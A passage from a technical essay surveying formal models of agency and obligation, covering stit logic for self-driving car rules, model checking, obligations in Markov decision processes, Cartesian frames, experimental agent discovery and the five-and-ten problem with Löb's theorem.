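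The theory also needs the number of actions to be finite, which ensures that at least one is optimal. If a car had infinitely many steering angles, each slightly better than the last, none would be optimal. It would then be trivially true that every optimal action guarantees a collision, and also that every optimal action guarantees there is none, so the car would be obligated both to collide and not to collide.

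### Rules for driving

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, applied Horty's theory to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. The rules are meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated four of the six:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
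- To change lanes, you do not have to wait forever for a perfect gap.

They found the other two, about areas of limited visibility and about avoiding accidents without causing new ones, too vague to translate.

Even the simplest rule has more than one translation. Let α be the car, let φ stand for a collision with the car ahead, and let ⊙ mean "ought". Two candidates for the first rule are:

- ⊙[α *cstit*: ¬φ]: the car ought to see to it that there is no collision.
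- ⊙[α *cstit*: ¬[α *dstit*: φ]]: the car ought to see to it that it does not deliberately bring about a collision.

The stricter version doesn't apply once a collision is unavoidable, because no action can then guarantee ¬φ. Nor does it apply over long periods in which no single action can guarantee safety. The weaker version always applies, but it permits a great deal. For example, pulling out doesn't guarantee a collision with the van, so the car doesn't deliberately bring that collision about, even on *h*₄, and a car that pulls out and crashes has still met the obligation.

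The rule about right of way was harder. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first considered an obligation not to proceed unless everyone else has given way. But if a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot avoid proceeding, this obligation requires it to ensure that everyone else gives way, which it cannot control. They replaced it with an obligation that a car not proceed if it has not been granted right of way. They also added a group obligation to grant somebody right of way, because otherwise every car could obey the rule by waiting forever.

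In the 2020 paper, they translated the rule about gaps as an obligation and concluded that RSS sometimes requires a car to force its way in. In the 2021 paper, they translated it as a permission, so a car may change lanes assertively but may also wait. The English versions of the rule differ by only a few words ("should not wait" and "do not have to wait").

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also argue that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident between two others. On their reading, RSS makes a self-driving car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and other cars. Now let φ be an accident between two other cars. The argument runs as follows:

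1. [α *dstit*: φ] means that the car deliberately sees to it that the accident happens. They read this as facilitating it.
2. The car refrains from facilitating the accident if it deliberately sees to it that it does not do this.
3. RSS allows the car to refrain from refraining, because accidents between other cars are not its concern.
4. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing.
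5. So RSS allows the car to facilitate the accident.

The fourth step is a theorem. Each of the car's actions either guarantees the accident or does not. To refrain is to take an action that does not guarantee the accident when another available action would have guaranteed it. To refrain from refraining is therefore to take an action that guarantees the accident.

The first step of the argument is weaker. In one of their examples, a car brakes repeatedly, which makes the car behind it do the same, and a third car runs into the second. If the third driver could still have stopped in time, at least one history in the braking car's action contains no accident, so the braking car did not see to the accident, deliberately or otherwise. The argument therefore covers only accidents that a car makes unavoidable, but most of what we would call facilitating an accident just makes it more likely. Their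 broader criticism of RSS may still be right, since a rule that ignores accidents between other cars seems to ignore these cases too.

### Checking a highway controller

A tree of infinitely long histories is too large to write down, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generate it from a *stit automaton*, a finite diagram of states and actions in which an action can lead to several next states. Each transition has a weight, and a rule combines the weights along a history into that history's value. For example, if each weight is the time left before a collision and the rule takes the smallest weight, a history's value is the shortest time to collision at any point along it.

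Their model-checking algorithm determines whether a car has a particular obligation in a given state. It works in two stages:

1. For each action available in that state, find the highest and lowest values of all the histories that begin with it. Discard the action if its highest value is below another action's lowest. The remaining actions are optimal.
2. Use an ordinary model checker, a program that tests whether every path through a finite system satisfies a formula, to see whether each optimal action guarantees what the obligation requires.

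In the original example, pulling out has values from −100 to 6 and staying is always worth 7, so the algorithm discards pulling out. But it treats everything outside the car's control, including the van driver's actions, as a single source of uncertainty, so it can miss an obligation that the car has under Horty's definition. If *h*₆ were worth 3, for example, staying would still dominate by the table, because 7 is greater than 6 and 3 is greater than 1. However, the values of staying would range from 3 to 7 and overlap with those of pulling out, so the algorithm would keep both actions.

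Shea-Blymyer and Abbas ran the algorithm on a controller that Alain Girault published in 2004 for cars that merge onto a highway, cruise and leave it. Girault had shown that no cars collide if all of them use his controller. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas modeled it as an automaton and allowed for other cars without the controller, which might hit this one in almost any state. Using the model checker, they found that the car has no obligation to avoid collisions in those states, because it cannot guarantee on its own that none will happen. It has no such obligation even on the condition that no collision ever happens, because the condition affects which actions count as optimal, but each of those actions still contains histories with a collision.

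They then removed most of the diagram's transitions to a collision, to represent another driver who avoids one, but kept the case in which the car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive. When they gave yielding a high weight, the car gained an obligation not to collide at the next step. When they changed the weights so that not yielding was also optimal, the car lost that obligation and gained permission to drive aggressively. In another test, a high weight on courteous cruising removed the car's permission to leave the highway early, which an ambulance might need.

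The algorithm calculates the obligations that follow from a designer's diagram and weights, including some she may not have noticed. It doesn't assess whether she was right to draw a transition to a collision or to give yielding a high weight. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also point out that having an obligation is different from meeting it, so a car can pass the check and still drive badly.

### Adding probabilities

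A designer usually has some idea of how likely other drivers are to ease off. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) extend the logic to Markov decision processes, which represent such information as probabilities. They intend it for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. Each visit to a state becomes a moment in the tree, and each action in A(*s*) becomes one of the agent's choices there. Makarova and Abbas add that an entry in A(*s*), such as "brake", is a type of action that can recur at many moments, while an element of *Choice* is a single instance of it.

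Expected value now takes the place of dominance. The quality of an action *K* at a moment *m* is

*Q*(*K*) = Σ Pr(*m*′ | *m*) · max *Q*(*K*′)

The sum runs over the moments *m*′ to which *K* can lead, and the maximum is over the actions *K*′ available at each of them. Let us return to the case in which *h*₁ is worth 9 and dominance gave no answer. Suppose the driver eases off nine times in ten, and that the van skids half the time when she doesn't. The qualities are

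*Q*(Pull out) = 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100)) = 3.15

*Q*(Stay) = 7

So the car ought to stay. If the driver eases off 97 times in 100, the value of pulling out rises to about 7.2 and pulling out becomes the optimal action. The car can then have an obligation to avoid a collision with a probability of at least 0.98, but it has no obligation to guarantee that none occurs. A designer who thinks that probability is too low has to change the values or impose a separate, stricter limit.

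The van's driver is no longer an agent in this model. The model replaces her choice with a probability, so the constraint that agents choose independently no longer applies.

The calculation uses the best action at *m*′, so it also assumes that the car will move back in after passing the truck. Pulling out does not by itself guarantee this. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore define *strategic* obligations, which are about what the agent ensures if it follows an optimal policy from now on. Their program finds an optimal policy, removes every action the policy doesn't take, and checks what remains.

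They tested the approach on a drone that carries biohazardous material across a small grid to a hospital. The drone gets a reward of 10 at the hospital and a penalty of 1 in any other cell. Wind pushes the drone off course in 30% of moves. The policy with the highest reward takes the shortest route, which almost always crosses a children's playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

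The drone has no such obligation by the theory's definition, because its optimal policy doesn't avoid the playground. The designers impose the obligation from outside and then change the policy to fit. The most successful of three methods adjusts the policy towards avoiding the playground whenever the probability of avoiding it is below 0.75, and towards higher reward whenever it is above. This method lowered expected reward from 142 to about 120. Another method, which always followed the average of the two directions, avoided the playground almost every time but lowered expected reward to just under 110.

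Makarova and Abbas consider whether the obligation reflects a second, unstated reward that the drone ought to maximise. But some requirements may not correspond to any reward that is added up step by step. In that case, someone has to assign a value to each whole history, and to do so she needs a statement of which histories are best. The obligation provides that statement, so the values follow from it. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this seems to make the second reward unnecessary, which conflicts with the basic idea in stit logic that obligations derive from values.

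Their own algorithm starts with a policy that meets the obligation and improves it one state at a time, considering only actions that keep the required probability high enough. They prove that it reaches a policy that no single permitted change can improve, but there may be a better policy that requires several changes at once. On a model with six states, the algorithm stopped at a value of 26.03, although the best permitted policy was worth 78.71. Random exploration helped, but in a second test on the same model, at most 42 runs in 100 found the best policy.

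Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried blocking forbidden actions during training. They generated 24 grids with coins that gave a reward, and required the agent to avoid the coins with a probability above 0.75. A filter called a shield blocked any action that would break this obligation. An agent trained on rewards alone behind the shield did not learn to avoid the coins. If the shield had been removed after training, the agent's policy would have avoided them less than 20% of the time on average. The shield had removed the forbidden actions from the agent's options, so training gave the agent no reason to reject them.

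### From recorded behaviour to a finite model

A model checker needs a finite list of states and transitions, which a neural network controlling a physical machine doesn't provide. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose using a DAC-MDP, a type of finite Markov decision process that Shrestha and colleagues introduced in 2020 and that is built from recordings of a system in operation. The model estimates where an action would lead from one recorded situation based on what happened in similar ones, called neighbours. Whoever builds the model decides how much data to use, how many neighbours to consult and how many candidate actions to include in each state.

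Their example is the cartpole, a standard test in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The finite model had 50,000 states with 15 actions in each, and more than three million transitions. They tested 20 formulas, such as whether the pole would stay near the vertical. For the formulas whose times they list, checking whether some policy could ensure the result took 47 to 63 seconds, and checking whether the controller ought to ensure it took 20 to 25 seconds.

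Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report running times as the results of the experiment. These show that the method can handle a model of this size, but not that it works on learned policies. The paper describes DAC-MDPs as accurate abstractions of neural policies, but the experiment contained no neural network, and the recordings came from a controller that pushed at random.

An engineer who replaces a real controller with such a model could lose important information. Random pushes soon let the pole fall, so the recordings probably contain little about how a skilled controller keeps it up for a long time. Two situations that the model treats as neighbours may need opposite pushes. The labels in this example record only which fifth of its range the pole's angle or the cart's position falls in, so no formula can require the pole to stay within two degrees of vertical. The number of actions in each state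 is a setting of the model, which the engineer could change without changing the cart.

A finite model can also omit options that depend on memory. In the drone example, a policy must do the same thing every time the drone is in a given cell. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered letting the drone cross the playground if it first visited a checkpoint where inspectors make its cargo safe. The best policy they found that visited the checkpoint had an expected reward below 40. A drone that could remember the visit would do better by taking the short route afterwards, but the model has no such policy. In the tree of histories, the moments before and after the visit are distinct, so the drone could act differently at each.

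Even if a model is accurate, its optimal policy may differ from the one a network has learned. To check the network, an engineer would have to record which action it takes in each of the 50,000 states and run the model checker on the result. If the computed probability that the pole stays up is 0.9, she still has to run the network on the real cart to find out whether the prediction holds.

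## An umbrella, the weather and the line between agent and environment

Stit logic leaves the modeller to decide which things are agents. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, study the division into agent and environment itself. They call each way of making it a frame, and "Cartesian" means that the agent is formally separate from everything else. A Cartesian frame over a set *W* of possible worlds has three parts:

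- *A*, the set of ways the agent can be;
- *E*, the set of ways the environment can be;
- a function, written ·, that assigns a world *a* · *e* in *W* to each pair of an *a* in *A* and an *e* in *E*.

The standard example is an agent that can carry an umbrella or not. Suppose the agent is a delivery robot with parcels on its back. The weather will be either rainy or sunny, and the robot can't yet tell which.

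| | Rain (*r*) | Sun (*s*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella (*u*) | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella (*n*) | *nr* | *ns* |

This looks like one of Savage's decision tables, but the cells contain worlds and there are no utilities or probabilities. Every row has a cell in every column, so the robot's choice never rules out any kind of weather. Stit logic has a similar requirement for agents who choose at the same moment.

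Like a Markov decision process, a Cartesian frame takes the agent's options as given. But once we have listed those options as rows, we can calculate what the agent can bring about, and how that changes when we draw the line between agent and environment somewhere else.

### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

We can represent a property of the world by the set of worlds that have it. "The parcels stay dry", for example, is the set {*ur*, *us*, *ns*}. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides with the same title, defines what the agent of a frame *C* can do about such a set *S*:

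Ensure(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : for some *a* in *A*, *a* · *e* ∈ *S* for every *e* in *E*}

Prevent(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : for some *a* in *A*, *a* · *e* ∉ *S* for every *e* in *E*}

Ctrl(*C*) = Ensure(*C*) ∩ Prevent(*C*)

The robot can ensure *S* if at least one row of the table lies entirely inside *S*. It can prevent *S* if at least one row lies entirely outside *S*, and it controls *S* if it can do both.

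The four worlds have 16 subsets. The robot can ensure seven of them: {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*}, the four sets with three members, and *W* itself. Ensuring a set prevents its complement, so the robot can prevent the seven complements. The only sets it can both ensure and prevent are {*ur*, *us*} and {*nr*, *ns*}, so it controls whether it has an umbrella and nothing else.

The robot can ensure that the parcels stay dry by taking the umbrella, but it can't ensure that they get wet, because they also stay dry if it leaves the umbrella behind and the sun shines. So if the parcels get wet, we can fairly say that the robot could have kept them dry, but if they stay dry, we can't say that it could have made sure they got wet.

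These definitions don't require us to decide what the robot's "output" is. Garrabrant's blog post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a speaker, whose output could be the movement of her mouth or her words. The current in the robot's motors, the raised umbrella and the dry parcels can all be properties the robot ensures.

The agent loses all control, however, when Garrabrant adds a third column for a meteor that strikes before the agent exists. Both rows lead to the same world *m* in that column, so no set can contain one whole row and exclude the other. The agent can still ensure {*ur*, *us*, *m*}, which means that it has an umbrella unless the meteor strikes. Deleting the column, an operation called *assuming*, restores its control. A realistic model of a robot will usually have a column like this, perhaps for a flat battery, so an engineer who says that the robot controls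 something has to say which failures she is assuming away.

### What a camera adds

Now suppose that the robot has a camera and can see the weather before it leaves. The frame gains two rows.

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| No umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |
| Umbrella if and only if rain | *ur* | *ns* |
| Umbrella if and only if sun | *nr* | *us* |

The table does not show looking at the sky as an event. The camera only makes *A* larger, because the robot can now pair either choice for rain with either choice for sun. With three kinds of weather there would be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. The robot also controls two more sets, {*ur*, *ns*} and {*nr*, *us*}, so it controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. The world *ur* appears in two rows, whereas in stit logic the actions partition the histories, so no two actions share a history.

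Garrabrant defines observation by this power to combine rows. The agent observes *S* if, for any two rows *a*₀ and *a*₁, some row *a* in *A* meets both of these conditions for every *e*:

- if *a* · *e* ∈ *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e*;
- if *a* · *e* ∉ *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*.

Let *S* be rain, {*ur*, *nr*}. To combine "umbrella" in the rain with "no umbrella" in the sun, we need a row with *ur* and *ns*. The robot without a camera has no such row, so it doesn't observe rain. With the camera, *A* contains a suitable row for every pair of rows we might want to combine.

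We can treat "umbrella" and "no umbrella" as the robot's basic options and build the other two policies from them, or we can just as well start with "match the rain" and "match the sun". "Umbrella" is then the conditional policy of matching the rain when it rains and matching the sun when it is sunny. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats neither description as privileged.

If *E* isn't empty, an agent can't observe anything it controls. Suppose it controls *S*. Then it has one row, *a*₀, whose results are all in *S*, and another, *a*₁, whose results are all outside *S*. If it also observed *S*, it would have a row that matches *a*₁ whenever its result is in *S* and matches *a*₀ whenever its result is outside *S*. No such row can exist, because *a*₁ has no results in *S* and *a*₀ has none outside it.

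Oddly, the definition also counts an agent with only one option as observing everything. If we bolt the umbrella to the robot and remove the camera, the robot's frame has one row. The only pair of rows to combine is that row with itself, so the robot counts as observing the weather. If we then unbolt the umbrella, the robot gains an option and stops observing the weather. The deterministic chess program, described completely, also has one row, so it controls nothing and observes everything, including its opponent's replies before they happen. "Observes" here means only that the set of options has a certain structure, so an engineer still has to test the camera to find out whether it works.

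### When two rows are one option

Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows as the same option if the rows have the same world in every column. They also merge identical columns, and they call two frames *biextensionally equivalent* if the frames match after this merging.

Suppose the robot can hold the umbrella in its left or its right gripper. The worlds in *W* record only whether it has an umbrella, so the two rows are identical and count as one option. If the worlds also recorded which gripper it uses, the rows would differ and count as two options.

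Less detailed worlds have the opposite effect. If we care only about the parcels, we can replace *ur*, *us* and *ns* with "dry" and *nr* with "wet". The four rows of the robot with a camera become:

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella | dry | dry |
| No umbrella | wet | dry |
| Umbrella if and only if rain | dry | dry |
| Umbrella if and only if sun | wet | dry |

Only two distinct rows remain, and the robot without a camera has the same two. The camera therefore adds no options for someone who cares only about dry parcels. If carrying an umbrella in the sun wastes battery power and our description of the worlds includes this, the extra rows become distinct again. The number of alternatives thus depends on how much of the outcome we describe, as well as on how much of the machine we describe, as we saw with the chess network.

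### Observation without a table

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) later defines observation without starting from rows and columns. A factored set describes each possibility by its values on several independent factors, and every combination of values gives exactly one possibility. For the robot with a camera, we can use three factors: the weather, a *wet rule* that says whether to take the umbrella if it rains, and a *dry rule* that says whether to take it if the sun shines. Each factor has two values, so the set has eight members.

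Two features of such a set are *orthogonal* if no factor helps to determine both. Let *A* now be a feature whose values are the agent's options, let *O* be an event, and let *V* be a description of everything the agent cares about. Then *A* observes *O* with respect to *V* if:

1. *A* is orthogonal to whether *O* happens;
2. *A* is orthogonal to *V*, given that *O* does not happen.

If both conditions hold, the agent can safely choose as if *O* were true. Its choice doesn't affect whether *O* is true, and if *O* is false, its choice doesn't affect anything it cares about.

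Let *V* record the weather and whether the robot has its umbrella. The wet rule observes rain, because the rule doesn't affect the weather and has no effect when the sun shines. Its programmer can write it assuming that it is raining. The robot without a camera has a single rule for both kinds of weather. That rule also determines whether the robot carries an umbrella in the sun, so the rule fails condition 2.

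The conditions exclude two well-known puzzles in which an agent sees something but can't safely treat it as settled. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a predictor fills a transparent box with money only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave behind a smaller sum next to it. The agent can see the money, but its presence depends on what the agent would choose, which violates condition 1. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. It asks the agent for money if the coin lands tails, and if the coin lands heads it pays the agent a larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent's choice doesn't affect the coin, so condition 1 holds. But what the agent would do after tails changes what it receives after heads, which violates condition 2. In both puzzles the environment contains a prediction of the agent, which makes it hard to separate the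 agent from the world it is reasoning about.

### One set of worlds, several agents

A factored set with two factors is almost the same as a Cartesian frame, but it doesn't record which factor is the agent. The four worlds in the first umbrella table don't record this either. We can draw the line between agent and environment in at least four ways.

| What counts as the agent | Rows | Columns | What the agent controls |
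| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The robot | 2 | 2 | Whether it has an umbrella |
| The weather | 2 | 2 | Whether it rains |
| The robot and the weather together | 4 | 1 | Every set except the empty set and *W* |
| A bystander | 1 | 4 | Nothing |

We can make the weather the agent by swapping the table's rows and columns, so that rain and sun become the rows. All the definitions still apply, and the weather can now ensure rain.

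We can also draw the line between agent and environment inside the robot. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving part of an agent into its environment *externalizing*, and moving part of the environment into the agent *internalizing*. Suppose different programmers write the wet rule and the dry rule, and we externalize the dry rule. The remaining agent has two rows, one with the worlds *ur*, *us* and *ns*, the other with *nr*, *us* and *ns*. It can still ensure that the parcels stay dry. But it controls nothing, not even whether the robot has an umbrella, because on a sunny day the other programmer's rule determines that.

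An option in this theory is therefore always an option *for* something, and the frame determines what. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning. If a person is holding a stick, we can reasonably count the stick as part of her or as part of her environment, and the optimal policy can depend on where we draw the boundary. But it would be strange to criticise the weather for choosing rain, so we want a reason to prefer some frames to others.

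### Looking for decisions by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental way to find agents. It suggests that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

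Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so it ends up in the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

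The model has three variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism*, which determines how it depends on the others. The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its direction. The experimenter changes the other mechanisms, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and records whether its decision rule changes too.

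| Change | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Best direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Mouse slips with probability 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

If the mouse switches to the left when the cheese moves, its rule responds to where the cheese is. The experimenter then has to check whether it responds because of the consequences of going left or right. To do so, she makes the mouse land in a random square whichever way it goes. If moving the cheese no longer changes the mouse's rule, the direction counts as a decision. A clockwork mouse that always runs right also finds the cheese 70% of the time, but it fails the test because it never switches.

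Another check separates what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese, so the algorithm labels the cheese, not the position, as the mouse's utility.

To apply the same test to the umbrella, suppose someone replaces it with one full of holes. A robot that learns from wet parcels will stop carrying it, but the rain will fall as often as before. The test therefore distinguishes the robot from the weather, although the two have the same formal role in a Cartesian frame.

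As in Gallow's causal models, the modeller chooses the values each variable can take. Kenton and colleagues advise her to include every possible outcome. But the test could show that taking the umbrella is a decision without showing whether the robot could have covered the parcels with a plastic sheet instead.

### What the test can miss

The last row of the mouse's table shows how a real decision can go undetected. If the experimenter only lowers the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.6, going right remains best, so even a perfectly rational mouse won't change its rule. A mouse that doesn't know the cheese has moved won't change its rule either. The proof that the algorithm finds every decision, and no false ones, assumes that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can make very large changes to every mechanism. Kenton and colleagues demonstrate the method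 on worked examples and suggest that it would be most practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

The algorithm also wrongly counts a robot and a human as a single agent if they share exactly the same goal. It doesn't recognise an agent's choice as a decision if the choice affects only someone else's utility.

The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues imagine a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. A factory builds the thermometer, which then gives a correct or incorrect reading. If the model includes all three stages, the blueprint is the decision and the correct reading is the utility. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, since a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If she leaves out only the reading, the blueprint is still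 the decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues regard all three models as reasonable.

The number of agents can also change with the choice of variables. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) uses those estimates to pick an action. The algorithm finds two agents with different goals when the two components have separate variables, but a coarser model of the same system contains only one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes further and argues that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another reveals none. So the test can rule out some frames, but only after someone has chosen the variables, and that choice partly determines where the line between agent and environment falls.

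For a learned policy, the result also depends on whether retraining counts as adapting. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reason the same way about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once the weights are frozen, the policy generally won't respond to a change in what its actions do. The training process would have produced a different policy under that change, so the agent is the training process.

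They see this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But it moves the decision away from the machine that people want to assess. A robot that plans its route each morning using a model of its umbrella would adapt as soon as someone corrected the model, so it could pass the test without retraining. A robot with a frozen policy might carry the leaky umbrella for years. If we ask whether that robot could have left the umbrella at home, we learn from the test only that different training would have produced a robot that did.

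## A program that reasons about its own output

In Kenton and colleagues' test, the experimenter is separate from the mouse and changes its surroundings to see how it responds. A program reasoning about its own output isn't separate from what it studies, and if it knows its own source code, it may be able to work out what it will choose before it chooses. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask which actions a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment could have taken, given that it will select exactly one.

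They leave this question open. They note that it may be hard to list the actions when the line between agent and environment is blurry, but they assume the list is given. They focus on how to evaluate each action on the list when the procedure will take only one. An engineer who assesses the deterministic chess program can decide what to leave out of her description. A program that assesses its own actions has less freedom, because its assessment determines what it does.

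### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the agent and its universe as two short programs, A and U. U returns 10 if A takes the $10 and 5 if A takes the $5. Each program can refer to the other's code and to its own, by a programming technique called quining. A works as follows:

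1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes the $5, U returns *x*, and if A takes the $10, U returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This happens even though the design seems cautious, since the agent takes the smaller bill only if it has a proof that the smaller bill pays more.

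The problem arises because "if *p*, then *q*" in the agent's logic is a *material conditional*, which is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. If *p* is false, the conditional is true whatever *q* is.

| Conditional | When the agent takes the $10 | When the agent takes the $5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If it takes the $5, it gets $5 | True | True |
| If it takes the $10, it gets $10 | True | True |
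| If it takes the $10, it gets nothing | False | True |

Let *P* be the sentence "if A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets nothing". *P* is true if the agent takes the $5 and false if it takes the $10. A proof of *P* would make the agent take the $5, and *P* would then be true.

To show that there is such a proof, Demski and Garrabrant use a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs and proofs. If the system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it also proves *P*. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

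□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" only for sentences *P* that it also proves. This is surprising because the statement seems to express no more than the system's confidence in its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which *P* is a contradiction. If arithmetic proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

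The agent ends up with the $5 in five steps:

1. Suppose that *P* is provable and that the agent searches for long enough to find a proof.
2. The agent then has a proof with *x* greater than *y*, so it takes the $5.
3. U returns 5, which makes the first half of *P* true. The agent doesn't take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
4. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, because it has the code of both programs. It therefore proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*".
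5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent has made no logical error, and everything it has proved is true. It takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5.

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but the agent's search has to end. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for proofs of limited length and applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called DupocBot cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against itself, such a proof would make both copies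 cooperate, so the bounded theorem implies that one exists if the length limit is high enough. A self-fulfilling proof can therefore help or harm an agent, depending on what the agent does when it finds one.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is rigged, because a proof can only lead it to the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two actions lead to, then take the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since the true payoffs are easy to prove. But we can replace U with a program that behaves identically and is much harder to analyse. A proof of the true payoffs then has to work through all the complicated code, while a spurious proof can bypass it and so hardly gets any longer. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* likewise predicts that a spurious proof is more likely to come first as the universe gets more complicated. *A Counterexample to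 an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against using proof length to tell genuine alternatives from spurious ones.

### Conditioning on an action with probability zero

An agent could use probabilities instead of proofs. Jeffrey's formula values an action by the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes it. The usual definition of a conditional probability is

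P(*B* | *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*A*)

Let *A* be "the agent takes the $10". If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, P(*A*) is 0 and so is P(*A* and *B*). The formula then gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent has no value for taking the $10 to compare with 5. An ideal Bayesian reasoner can't easily avoid this certainty, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including the output of a known program on a known input.

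Real hardware sometimes fails, so we might insist that the agent is never quite certain. Every action then has some probability and every value is defined, but the values may be the wrong ones to compare. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse action and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose the chance of a hit is one in a million and that resetting a damaged agent costs $20 (both numbers are invented). Then

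Value of taking the $5 = 5

Value of taking the $10 = 10 − 20 = −10

The agent takes the $5. Both numbers are correct as forecasts. Anyone who saw this agent take the $10 should conclude that its circuits were damaged. But the damage would have caused the agent to take the $10, and the agent needs to know what would happen as a result of taking it. It also doesn't matter how rare cosmic rays are. If the chance of a hit were one in a thousand, the value of taking the $10 would still be −10, because the calculation assumes that the agent has taken it.

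Uncertainty doesn't remove spurious proofs either. As Demski and Garrabrant note, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong when it reasons about that case.

Causal decision theory avoids this mistake. It changes only the action and what the action influences, as in Gallow's model of the bets, so the agent stays undamaged and gets $10. Soares and Fallenstein object that this requires a model in which the action is a single variable, whereas an accurate description of the machine contains only transistors. A model without the transistors may omit real effects of a choice. For example, one action may need so much more computation than another that the machine overheats.

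### Doing what you have proved you won't do

Another remedy is to make it harder for the agent to predict itself. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum discussion, describes the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will take the $5 takes the $10 instead. More generally, the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take.

The rule blocks the argument at step 2. A proof of *P* no longer guarantees that the agent takes the $5, because it might also have proved that it won't take the $10 and therefore taken it. To exclude this, the proof system would have to show that it contains no such proof. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that showed this would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't do that. (The argument is simplest for an agent whose search has no limit.)

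If the proof system is sound, the agent never has to act on the rule. If it proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. So the agent can't rule out either bill by proof, even though its code determines which one it takes. But if the axioms contained a mistake, the agent might do something terrible because it had proved that it wouldn't.

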